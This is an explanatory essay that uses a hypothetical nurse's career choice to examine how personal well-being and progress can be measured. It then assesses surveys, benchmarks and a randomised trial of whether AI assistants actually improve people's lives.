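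Family well-being, financial stability and health again ranked highest, with weights typically 5 to 20 times the average. The health of one's children had a weight 67 times the average, while life satisfaction had only about twice the average. Signs of status had weights in the bottom tenth. The social desirability of an aspect explained only 15 per cent of the differences between weights, which suggests that wanting to look good had a limited effect on people's choices. If these choices reflect what people want, a score like Maya's should not be judged only by how well it predicts life satisfaction.

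The weights participants gave varied widely, and far more within groups of similar age, sex and income than between those groups. Knowing that Maya is a nurse with a young daughter would therefore reveal little about how much she values freedom.

Benjamin and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why someone might have little of something. She may not care about it, so a bit more would be worth little to her, or she may care but be unable to get it, so a bit more would be worth a lot. Maya's score of 4 for freedom and her high weight for it fit the second reason. The older colleague on her ward might also score 4, but a better rota would help her much less if she has never minded other people setting her shifts.

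## Why progress in one person's life is hard to define

Maya's score can rise without her life getting better, because the score tracks only what someone chose to include. In The Roots of Progress' *What is progress?*, Jason Crawford separates two kinds of progress. Progress in *capabilities* is a growing ability to do whatever we decide to do, through more knowledge, better tools, more wealth or better organisation. (This is looser than Sen's use of the word.) Progress in *outcomes* is movement towards what is ultimately good, so defining it requires a theory of what is good.

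Crawford is writing about whole societies, but the distinction also applies to one person. If Maya finishes her prescribing course and builds up savings, she can do more than before. Whether her life is better depends on what she does with these gains and on the standard someone uses to judge it. Standards can differ greatly. Crawford mentions the biologist David Graber, who valued a wild and healthy planet over human happiness, a standard by which almost everything people do is the opposite of progress.

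Crawford thinks that better capabilities lead, on the whole, to better outcomes. This is easier to believe of a country than of one person, because the claim allows for exceptions and Maya could be one. A reader of The Roots of Progress newsletter similarly objected that a rich person in a rich society can be miserable and a poor person in a poor society can be fulfilled.

### Four theories of a good life

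Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius's value fulfilment theory is closest to desire theories but defines well-being by a person's values instead of everything she wants.

Suppose Maya has run her practice for a year. She worries about money most evenings and enjoys fewer of her days than she did on the ward. But she sets her own hours and methods, which she wanted most. She has also become a much better clinician, though she hardly sees her friends.

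| Theory | What makes a life go well | Maya's year |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure and less pain | Worse, because her days are less pleasant |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Better, if she wanted freedom more than the things she lost |
| Objective list | Having certain goods, even if one doesn't want or enjoy them | Mixed, with more knowledge and achievement but less friendship |
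| Value fulfilment | Realising the values that suit one, over the long term | Probably better, if freedom suits her and she can keep the practice going |

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which could give Maya the experience of running a thriving practice for the rest of her life without her ever treating a patient. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so believing that such activities matter in themselves is useful. This could explain why people distrust the machine even if hedonism is true, but it is no reason to think hedonism is true.

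Desire theorists have had to refine their view several times. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user want it badly every morning. If every satisfied desire improved a life, taking the drug would improve the user's life. Theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Another problem case is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or gardener because he doesn't know what either would be like. He might have a better life outside the monastery. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, which is a demanding condition for Maya, who has never run a business.

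Even informed desires may be the wrong standard for progress. Aristotle held that we desire things because we think they are good, rather than thinking them good because we desire them. Maya wants longer appointments because they let her treat frightened patients properly. It would be strange to say that longer appointments are good for her only because she wants them.

Objective lists avoid that problem. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as typical items. On such a list, Maya's distance from her friends would count as a loss even if she didn't mind it. Critics call these lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. A compromise is to count an item only if the person also wants or enjoys it, but this gives up much of the list's advantage, since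 losing her friends would no longer count against Maya's year if she had stopped caring about them.

Under Tiberius's theory, people can be wrong about their own values without being judged by someone else's. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* explains that, for Tiberius, valuing something means wanting it, having feelings about it and judging that it gives one reasons to act. A value suits a person if it fits her desires and emotions, she endorses it on reflection, and she can realise it together with her other values over time. Becoming ward manager may fail this test for Maya, because the work bores her. *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* (Fabian, 2023) connects the account with self-determination theory, which similarly distinguishes goals a person believes in from goals she pursues out of shame.

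The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the case of someone so depressed that she values nothing. Her life is surely going badly, but she has no values that it fails to fulfil. The critic suggests that people may have a basic need to care about something. If so, value fulfilment is only part of what makes a life go well, and an assessor would also have to look at needs.

### When a person's priorities change

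A person's values can change as her life does. If people adapt most of their values to what they can attain, as Schwartz reports, Maya's score could change simply because her values did. Suppose she scores 4 for freedom and 7 for joy, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Her total is 5.2. If she gives up hope of more freedom and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, her total rises to 6.1, although she has no more freedom or joy than before. Security works the other way round. Once her rent is safe, she cares less about security, so a score based on her new weights would give her less credit for having achieved it.

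Schwartz and Bardi (1997), in *Influences of adaptation to communist rule on value priorities in Eastern Europe*, compared teachers and students from nine Eastern and twelve Western European countries. They expected people who had adapted to communist rule to value hierarchy and conservatism more, and autonomy, equality and mastery less. The answers largely fit this prediction. But the countries also differed in wealth, religion and earlier history, and the study didn't follow anyone as their circumstances changed.

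In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 to see how much each person's values changed. They ranked each person's nine values by importance at the start and the end, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.61. For comparison, if someone's seventh value moved to the top and the others kept their order, the correlation would be 0.65. The youngest generation averaged 0.48 and the baby boomers 0.64.

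Some of that apparent change is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who rated a value higher than others did in one survey still did so in a later one. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Few people can have changed their values that much in one year and then barely changed them over the next eleven. If the whole first-year drop from 1 to 0.53 is noise, the underlying correlation over twelve years is about 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83.

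Some values did shift, mainly among younger people, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about stimulation and power. People who answer surveys for twelve years may be unusual, so *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reanalysed the same survey using data from 10,860 adults, including many who had taken part only once or twice. It also found that values keep changing in adulthood, and that they change more among younger adults.

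Big events seem to change people's values less than one might expect. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 samples, reports moderate to high stability even through potentially life-changing transitions, and small changes that rarely matched theorists' predictions. This counts against a strong version of Schwartz's account of adaptation. Some shifts are also brief. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to their earlier level, according to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*. Averaging Maya's answers from several calm months would therefore measure her priorities better than relying on her answers from the week after a burglary.

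### Should earlier or later priorities decide?

Stable averages don't rule out a large change in one person. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and also changes what she cares about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from descriptions alone. Tasting it is unlikely to change anyone's core values, but having a child might change someone's values as well as teach her what being a parent is like.

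Paul argues that such experiences are a problem for the usual way of making decisions, in which people imagine how good each outcome would be and choose the best. Maya can't do this if she doesn't know what running a practice is like. And if running one would change her priorities, she also has to decide which priorities to use.

The first difficulty is probably manageable in her case. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate how much they would like them. Maya has run clinics, managed a household budget and worked alone at night, and she can ask nurses who own practices what surprised them.

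The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers the second difficulty by treating a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a group making a joint decision. On his account, Maya averages how good an option is according to each self's values, giving some selves more weight than others if she has reason to. Suppose the practice is better than the hospital by 0.9 points on her present priorities and worse by 0.6 on the priorities she would have after a few years of running it. If both count equally, the practice leads by 0.15. It stays ahead as long as her present priorities get more than 40 per cent of the weight.

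This is a sensible way to avoid basing the rest of a life on one moment, but Maya still has to decide how much weight each self deserves. The method also assumes that a point means the same to all of them. If her future self is simply harder to please, her lower scores might not mean that the practice is worse.

Maya's later approval could also come partly from being in a better mood. Ye, Bardi and Ng (2025), in *Happiness may Shape What We Value*, followed new students in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Students who started with higher life satisfaction or self-esteem later gave more importance to values such as openness to new experiences and personal achievement. Values predicted later well-being only once, in Hong Kong. So if Maya is happy in her practice and says that freedom matters more to her than ever, her happiness may have led her to value freedom more. Her new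 priorities are therefore not fully independent evidence that she chose well.

There may be no clear point at which a person's old priorities stop and new ones start. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many such changes build up over long periods.

### Getting used to gains and losses

People also adapt to changes in their lives. In Big Think's *The Well-Lived Life*, Crawford writes that after many major events, such as marrying, losing a job or having a child, people's mood eventually returns to where it was. He concludes that happiness surveys mostly measure how fast a life has been improving or worsening, and are a poor guide to how good that life is. He would rather ask whether people achieve their goals and fulfil their values.

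The evidence for adaptation is more mixed than this suggests. Using a German survey that questions the same people every year, the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues found that people who married were, on average, about as satisfied with their lives a few years later as they had been before. People who lost their jobs stayed less satisfied, many of them even after finding new work, and people who became severely disabled also showed lasting drops in satisfaction. Mood may recover faster than life satisfaction, but these results make it unsafe to assume that Maya would eventually get used to every loss.

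Crawford's chapter also includes evidence that doesn't fit his conclusion well. Richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, and researchers have found no upper limit to this pattern. If surveys captured only recent changes, people who had been rich for decades should report about the same happiness as everyone else. Rich people may be happier because they compare themselves with poorer people, or because money brings benefits that don't wear off. Under either explanation, surveys could be measuring more than recent change.

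Value fulfilment has a similar problem. Crawford says people can accumulate achieved values without limit. But Tiberius accepts that a person's standards of success can shift over time, according to the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*. When Maya worked on the ward, she would have called one free weekend a month freedom. After two years in her practice, she might call a year with three a month a bad one. If she scores herself by her current standard each time, her freedom could appear to fall even though her free weekends have tripled. If she recorded the number of free weekends as well as the rating, she could at least see what had happened.

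#### Preferences that fit the cage

Adaptation is more troubling when someone stops wanting what she can't have. The political theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen and Nussbaum look at capabilities instead of satisfaction partly because they worry about people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they no longer complain of it.

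Maya's older colleague, who ranks freedom near the bottom and has no other hospital within reach, may be such a case. Tiberius's test would reveal the problem if her feelings still conflicted with that ranking, for example if she envied every nurse who left. But feelings can adapt too, and someone who had adapted completely would pass the test. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic discusses the extreme version, a slave who has come to value his life. Tiberius's theory can explain why his life might be going badly, but it also allows that his life could be going well under certain conditions, and many people would reject the theory for that reason.

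Ignoring such preferences also causes problems. Disabled people often report that they live well, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the habit of dismissing this as mere adaptation. It is disrespectful to tell people that they don't know their own good, particularly if the person saying so has never lived as they do. Everyone's preferences adapt to circumstances, yet people rarely discount a wealthy person's contentment for that reason.

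So we can't dismiss a preference just because it has adapted. But the adaptation does give others a reason to widen the person's options and see what she does, which they can do without overruling her. If the hospital let Maya's colleague choose her own shifts and she still asked the manager to set them, that would be good evidence that she never minded. If she started swapping nights for mornings within a month, her earlier ranking mostly reflected the rota.

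### When one person's gain is another's loss

Some of what people want, such as status, depends on how they compare with others. If five nurses on a ward rank one another by skill, one can move up only if another moves down.

Maya's status depends on how she compares with other nurses, so it can change even when her ability doesn't. If the best nurse on the ward retires, Maya moves up one place without learning anything, and if a better nurse joins, she moves down without getting any worse. If she opened a practice, she might start comparing herself with other practice owners and feel like a beginner again.

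People can avoid this conflict by finding status in different groups. Maya could be the most admired nurse in her practice while her old classmate is the most admired on the ward. But if Maya wants to be ahead of that classmate, she can succeed only if the classmate fails. That may still be progress for Maya, but it can't be progress for both, which matters to anyone advising them both.

### Values without a common scale

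Maya's two jobs tied at 6.0 when her four values had equal weights. If they really were exactly as good as each other, the smallest improvement to either should settle the matter. Yet few people would choose a career because the hospital had bought a better kettle. Philosophers use this kind of case in the *small-improvement argument*:

1. Neither the hospital job nor the practice is better than the other.
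2. The hospital job with £300 a year more would be better than the hospital job as it is.
3. If the hospital job and the practice were equally good, the improved hospital job would therefore be better than the practice.
4. But the improved hospital job isn't better than the practice.
5. So the two original jobs aren't equally good either.

Joseph Raz concludes that such options are *incommensurable*, meaning neither is better and they aren't equal. Ruth Chang thinks we can still compare them, using a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. On either view, giving each option a single total misrepresents Maya's choice, because either one total is larger or the two are equal.

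A common reply is that Maya may just be unsure which job is better. If her estimate of the difference could be wrong by a whole point, £300 is too little to settle the question. This explains her hesitation just as well, without giving up the single scale. Chang answers that people hesitate in the same way between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea when they have tasted both and have little left to find out. That seems convincing for drinks but less so for careers, where Maya's forecasts are uncertain enough to explain most of her difficulty.

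T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory could say how the different parts of well-being compare, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people do weigh them, for instance when considering a well-paid job far from friends and family. But a person can choose between two jobs without having found that one was better, and may afterwards care more about the one she picked.

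### The order of the years

Even if Maya only wanted pleasure, she would have to decide whether to trust her memory of it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for another half a minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more, apparently because they judged it by how it ended.

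Maya might similarly remember a year of eleven good months and a terrible December as worse than a dull year that ended with a holiday. A diary kept during the year is better evidence of how much joy she felt than her memory is. Her memory still matters because she has to live with it and will use it to decide what to do next, but the cold-water experiment suggests that it can mislead her in those decisions.

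The end of a period might matter for a better reason than a quirk of memory. Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Dale Dorsey, have argued that the order of events affects how good a life is. Suppose one person's life scores 3, 5 and 7 in three successive decades, and another's scores 7, 5 and 3. The totals are the same, but many people would prefer the first life. Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism can't explain this preference, because it measures pleasures only by their length and intensity. A hedonist could say that the totals aren't really equal, since the person whose life improves has more to look forward to and the other has more to regret. This explains some of the preference, but perhaps not all of it. If Maya's hard years on the ward taught her what she needed to run a good practice, they seem less wasted than equally hard years that didn't lead to anything.

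The philosopher Ben Bramble goes further and argues that we can assess well-being only over a whole life. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether Maya was better off this year than last. Ben Bradley has replied to this argument. Most people would find its conclusion hard to accept, since someone who spends March in agony with a slipped disc and recovers in April is surely better off in April.

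### Changes that count as progress on any view

Some comparisons don't depend on settling these disputes. Suppose a local clinic offers Maya a salaried post in which she would score 7 for freedom, 6 for joy, 9 for security and 6 for status. At the hospital she scores 4, 5, 9 and 6. Her weighted total changes by

ΔS = 3 × w(freedom) + 1 × w(joy)

This is positive whenever she gives positive weight to freedom or joy and negative weight to neither. Her present and future selves can disagree about how much freedom matters and still agree that the post is better. She also doesn't need to know how much security a point of freedom is worth, because she isn't giving up any security.

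The four theories also agree, if the rest of her life stays the same. Her days would be more pleasant, she would have more of what she wants, and she would realise a value that suits her without losing friends, health or knowledge. Philosophers can agree that a thing is good while disagreeing about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about the progress of societies, where a theorist may treat well-being as a set of incommensurable values as long as they are connected in practice, since nobody has to trade off values that tend to improve together.

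"If the rest of her life stays the same" is a large assumption. Crawford says that when all the measures of a society's progress improve, we can be confident that well-being is improving too. But the measures have to cover what matters, and Maya's four words leave out her daughter, her friends and her back. She should check those before calling the clinic post an improvement.

Small doubts about the weights needn't prevent a judgement. Maya could write down the lowest and highest weight she could defend for each value, then check whether the same option comes out best across those ranges. Treating a painful back would pass this test for almost anyone, even if it cost a little money. Opening the practice as she first planned would fail it, because whether that option comes out best depends on how much weight she gives to security.

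## What tests and trials show about AI assistants and people's goals

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that advises a person or acts on their behalf. Suppose Maya asks one to find after-school care for her daughter. A tester could check whether it found a place she can afford that has a vacancy. A tester could also judge whether the assistant's answer is good advice for a parent. Or a researcher could check three months later how Maya and her daughter are doing.

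The assistant might find Maya the kind of club she asked for and explain the choice thoughtfully, and her life might still get worse. If the club stays open until seven, she may start accepting late shifts, and her four weekday suppers with her daughter, which she cares about more, may drop to two. A good result on a test of tasks or answers is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant improves people's lives.

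### What people want from AI

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is based on interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's AI model, in 159 countries. A version of Claude interviewed them in 70 languages during one week in December 2025. It asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and followed up on the answers. Anthropic then used Claude to assign each person's main wish to one of nine categories.

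| Category | What people wanted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | To hand over routine work and do the rest better | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | To grow, feel better or change their habits | 13.7% |
| Life management | Help with schedules, planning and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Income and economic security | 9.7% |
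| Societal transformation | Solutions to problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | To start or expand a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | To gain knowledge and skills | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | To make art, games, music or books | 5.6% |

Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they often named something outside work. Some wanted AI to handle their e-mail so they could have more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia described cooking with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. These people wanted efficiency as a means to something else, and the interviewer had to ask a follow-up question to find that out, just as one would with Maya's wish for security.

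Greater efficiency at work doesn't always lead to more leisure, however. An American healthcare worker who received 100 to 150 messages a day said that AI had relieved the pressure of documentation, leaving them with more patience with the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. Maya might want the same, because she values treating frightened patients properly.

The nine categories mix means with ends. Someone who wants to start a business may be after money, independence or a chance to prove a rival wrong, and all of these would count as entrepreneurship. In East Asia, 15 per cent of people wanted financial independence, and those who did often linked it to family duty. One Korean user, for example, needed money to support their parents in retirement.

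Assigning each person to one category also hides how their wishes are connected. Suppose Maya wants an assistant to write up her notes so she can leave on time and eat with her daughter. Her answer could count as professional excellence, life management or time freedom, depending on which part Claude treats as the main one. If the interviewer had stopped asking earlier, more people would probably have been placed in the work categories.

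Anthropic also combines the categories into broader groups. Roughly a third of people wanted more time, money or mental energy, a quarter wanted better work, and a fifth wanted to become better or healthier people. The rest mostly wanted to make something or improve the world.

These answers show what people hope AI can provide, which may differ from what they value most. Close relationships have no category of their own. Physical health accounts for only 8 per cent of the wishes for personal transformation, or about 1 per cent of all interviewees, although some people also hoped that AI would help to cure diseases. By contrast, family well-being and health ranked near the top in the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues. People probably ask for help with tasks such as e-mail because they don't expect a chatbot to make their families happy.

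#### Who took part

With so many interviews, chance would move the largest share, 18.8 per cent, by only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Bias is a much bigger problem. Everyone interviewed was an active Claude user, so people who had tried AI and given up on it were missing. About 38,000 interviewees, nearly half, came from North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 came from sub-Saharan Africa.

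Using the company's own model to sort the answers adds another risk. If Claude tended to file wishes for family time under productivity, it would repeat the mistake across thousands of interviews, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it. Independent coders could check a few hundred transcripts to see how often they agreed with Claude. The results are still useful as a list of things people want from AI, but the exact shares shouldn't be used to judge what matters to any one user.

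### Can AI models complete everyday tasks?

OpenAI released *LifeVal*, a benchmark (a set of scored test tasks), on 2 November 2026. It measures how well AI models help with things like finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork.

OpenAI started with large surveys of how people spend their time, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which is based on a CNN report. An assistant can't do some of the most common activities for people, such as sleeping and eating, so the company asked around 4,000 people what they would like help with.

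Asking was sensible, because the time someone spends on an activity doesn't show whether they want to hand it over. Maya may spend an hour cooking with her daughter and ten minutes on a tax form, and want help only with the form.

Accounts differ on who answered the survey. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes 3,995 demographically representative respondents. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), refers to feedback from thousands of ChatGPT users. Both could be accurate if OpenAI chose users who matched the wider population.

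A smaller group of about 100 users then wrote the tasks, described the personal information they would give the assistant, and drew up a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each task. The users had to show that they understood the subject. For instance, someone who proposed a financial planning task was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

#### How a rubric becomes a score

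Here is an invented rubric for Maya's request, with the results for one club that an assistant might suggest.

| Criterion | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open until at least six | 3 | Met |
| Within Maya's budget | 3 | Met |
| Has a vacancy this term | 2 | Not met |
| Close to the school | 1 | Met |
| Application form filled in | 1 | Met |

The assistant scores 8 out of 10 for a club that can't take Maya's daughter. As with a weighted sum of values, the total hides a serious failure. Maya could avoid this by awarding points only if the club has a vacancy.

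An average across many tasks is similarly ambiguous. A score of 80 per cent could mean that a model completed four out of five tasks perfectly and failed the rest, or that it left something out of every task. If Maya knew which tasks the first model failed, she could rely on it for the others, but she would have to check all of the second model's work.

Letting users write the rubrics is one of LifeVal's strengths, because they know what answer would be useful to them. But a parent who cares mainly about cost and one who cares mainly about small groups would mark the same list of clubs differently. A high score shows that a model can satisfy the people who wrote the tasks, but not that it would infer Maya's priorities correctly.

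#### What the scores show

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 80 per cent overall, compared with 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The company also published results for some individual tasks.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding a new home that suits a family's budget and needs | 100% |
| Organising volunteers before a flood | 98.0% |
| Arranging to watch a match with a grandmother who lives far away | 96.3% |
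| Finding a kindergarten after a move | 93.1% |
| Planning meals for a parent with diabetes | 90.4% |

These five scores average 95.6 per cent, well above Astra's overall result, so the examples alone give too favourable an impression of the model. If the overall score is a plain average, Astra must have scored much lower on many of the other tasks.

Even a high score doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) describes the diabetes task as producing meal suggestions, a schedule for the first week and questions for the medical team, and notes that someone still has to check such a plan. A score of 90.4 per cent could reflect a harmless omission, such as a missing shopping list, or a dangerous error, such as a meal that doesn't suit the parent's medication.

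The gain of about 31 points between the two models is too large to be chance. Even if the benchmark had only 100 pass-or-fail tasks, chance would produce a difference of no more than about 13 points in 95 per cent of cases. But the gain may overstate how much better the newer model is at everyday tasks. The company says it used LifeVal over the past year to improve its models as well as to measure them, and models can get better at the kinds of task in a benchmark without improving as much at others.

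Nobody outside the company can easily check this because, according to IT之家, the full set of tasks, the scoring code and the margins of error are not public. An independent team could test the two models on new tasks with different users to see whether the gap between them is still as large.

#### When the task is the point

Jenny Yang, a researcher at the company, told CNN that the aim is to give people more time. This fits what many of Anthropic's interviewees wanted. But some tasks matter because of who does them. HeadTopics mentions that Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, drew criticism after describing how she used AI to summarise what makes her daughter special for a school project. The critics may have felt that the purpose of the project was for Mayer to think about her daughter.

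Maya could reasonably let an assistant compare the fees of ten clubs. If it wrote her daughter's birthday card, the card might be better written but mean less to both of them. A rubric that scores only the finished card doesn't measure that loss. The same task can be a chore for one person and a pleasure for another, so we can't decide which tasks an assistant should take over from a list of tasks alone.

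### Are the answers good for people?

Some benchmarks judge whether an AI model's advice would help a person flourish. Hilliard and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known example, the *Flourishing AI Benchmark*, in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. It has seven dimensions:

- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- happiness and life satisfaction
- meaning and purpose
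- mental and physical health
- financial and material stability
- faith and spirituality

The benchmark contains 1,229 questions, some with correct answers and others open-ended. Language models score the open answers, and can also score an answer on dimensions other than the one its question belongs to. If Maya asks whether to work every weekend to pay off a debt, advice that considers only the debt might score well on financial stability and badly on close relationships.

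A geometric mean then combines the scores, so a model can't fully make up for a weak dimension with strong ones. In the 2025 results, the best of the 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The models did particularly badly on faith, character and meaning. AI models have changed a lot since then, so these results are a poor guide to how current assistants would score.

#### Whose idea of flourishing?

Choosing the benchmark's dimensions is a value judgment. Six of the seven come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's account of human flourishing, and the seventh, faith, is an addition. Rohrer and Schmukle found that people disagree widely about how important faith is, so a benchmark that gives it the same weight for everyone is especially likely to misrepresent individuals.

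The choice can make a noticeable difference. Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 35 on faith. Its geometric mean is

(80⁶ × 35)^(1/7) ≈ 71

If the benchmark left faith out, the same model would score 80. But leaving faith out gives it a weight of zero, which would misrepresent a religious user just as badly, so neither total is neutral. Publishing the seven scores separately would be more informative and let people decide which ones matter to them.

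The list also has no dimension for freedom, the value Maya gives the most weight. An assistant could persuade her to stay at the hospital by pointing to her finances, her health and her colleagues. That answer might score well on several dimensions even if it barely mentioned her wish to set her own hours.

#### What AI judges can and can't see

AI judges can mark thousands of answers quickly using the same instructions. But they may miss the same problems as the models they are judging, or give higher marks to a familiar style of advice. Human experts could mark a sample of the answers to test this, although they would also disagree about some. For example, a priest and a debt counsellor might well give different marks to the same answer to Maya's weekend question.

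A more basic limitation is that the judge sees only the text. Advice to ring a friend gets the same mark whether or not Maya follows it. Good advice can also fail because it comes at the wrong time, or because the person has heard it before and needs practical help. Scoring answers is useful for catching advice that neglects part of someone's life, but it can't show that higher-scoring advice leaves people better off.

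### Do people's lives improve?

In the interviews, 81 per cent of people said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. One useful step is a low standard, though, and people who have not benefited from AI are less likely to keep using it. The researchers also measured the share of all interviewees who had experienced or witnessed particular benefits and harms.

| Benefit | Had seen it | Related harm | Had seen it |
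|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 37% | Time savings that proved illusory | 17% |
| Learning | 30% | Loss of thinking skills | 8% |
| Better decisions | 19% | Unreliable answers | 29% |
| Economic opportunity | 19% | Lost work or income | 4% |
| Emotional support | 13% | Emotional dependence | 5% |

Saving time on a task doesn't always give a person more free time. Some interviewees had to spend the time they saved checking the AI's work, or found that others now expected more of them. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all. But a software engineer in Mexico could now leave on time to collect the children from school and play with them. If an assistant saved Maya an hour a day in her own practice, she could go home earlier or book three more patients, and she would score higher on a measure of productivity if she booked the patients.

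Emotional support from AI can also do harm that the user doesn't notice at the time. A South Korean user whose friendship had become strained started talking to Claude more, because it seemed to understand. The user later called this a stupid choice and said they had lost the friend because of it. The conversations may well have been comforting, but by the standard of self-determination theory, the user lost a source of relatedness. Other people, including Ukrainians living through the war, turned to AI when they had nobody else, so the effect depends partly on what AI replaces.

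People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. This suggests that people can want a kind of help and also doubt that it is good for them, so their requests alone are an incomplete guide to their goals. The finding doesn't show how many people actually become dependent.

#### A randomised trial of personal advice

Interviews can't show how people would have fared without AI, so researchers need to assign people to different conditions at random and compare the groups afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran such a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) report it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

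In one study, some participants spent about 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from 2024, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it. When researchers followed up two to three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the advice, but the advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over the casual conversation.

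If people's reports are accurate, the 75 per cent figure shows how much a single conversation with an assistant can influence them, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the advice. People may be most willing to follow suggestions that are easy or that they already planned to act on. If the model told Maya to go to bed earlier and she did so twice, she might truthfully report that she had followed its advice.

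The trial was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. With 2,302 people split evenly between two groups, and nobody dropping out, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 1151) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that is about a quarter of a point. Uneven groups or missing answers would make the trial less sensitive. So the result is evidence against a large general benefit from one conversation, but the trial could have missed a small one.

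A benefit in one part of life might also be too small to show up in overall well-being. Suppose advice improves someone's friendships by one point out of 10, and friendships count for 10 per cent of her overall well-being. Her overall score would rise by only 0.1 points. Asking about her friendships directly would be much more likely to detect the change.

Two or three weeks is also a short time in which to judge career advice. If Maya followed a suggestion to open her practice, she would still be filling in forms then, with more worries than before and none of the freedom, so her well-being might fall before it rose. Three weeks should be long enough to notice a difference from advice about sleep. The trial is therefore better evidence about quick changes than about major decisions.

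#### Why purpose-built apps may look better

Trials of AI apps designed to support well-being have looked more promising than the British trial. One involved 1,964 women in Mexico and another 486 students in the United States. The British trial tested a general assistant, but that may not explain the difference in results, because the trials also differ in other ways that could affect them.

One difference is who takes part. A representative sample includes many people who are content and have no pressing problem, so a conversation can do little for them. Students under stress, or women who can't easily see a counsellor, may have more to gain, so the same app could work well in one group and appear useless in another. The gains would still be real, but they would be a poor guide to what Maya could expect, because she has friends she could ring and a doctor she could see.

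People can also use an app repeatedly for weeks, whereas the British participants had one conversation. Practising a skill such as noticing anxious thoughts probably takes more than 20 minutes. An app that sends reminders might help mainly because it gets people to practise, and a general assistant could do that too if someone set it up to.

The comparison group matters at least as much. Suppose a trial measured changes in well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 and got these invented results.

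| Group | Average change |
|---|---|
| Advice from an AI assistant | +0.4 |
| Casual conversation with the assistant | +0.4 |
| No conversation | +0.1 |

The advice improves well-being by 0.3 compared with no conversation, but adds nothing compared with casual conversation. A trial with only one of these comparison groups would show only one of these results. People who receive an app also know they are getting help, and may give more favourable answers because they expect to feel better. A casual conversation controls for some of this, unlike a waiting list.

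The right comparison depends on what someone would otherwise do. If Maya would have spent the evening worrying alone, having no conversation is a realistic comparison, but if she would have rung a friend who also runs a business, researchers should compare the assistant with that friend. Most people have some choice of this kind, so a trial in which an assistant beats a waiting list is weak evidence that it is the best use of their time.

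A fairer test of purpose-built apps would randomly assign people from one population to such an app, a general assistant, casual conversation or no AI, and follow them for several months. It should also use current models, which may give better advice than GPT-4o. However, a higher LifeVal score is not evidence that they do more for people's well-being.

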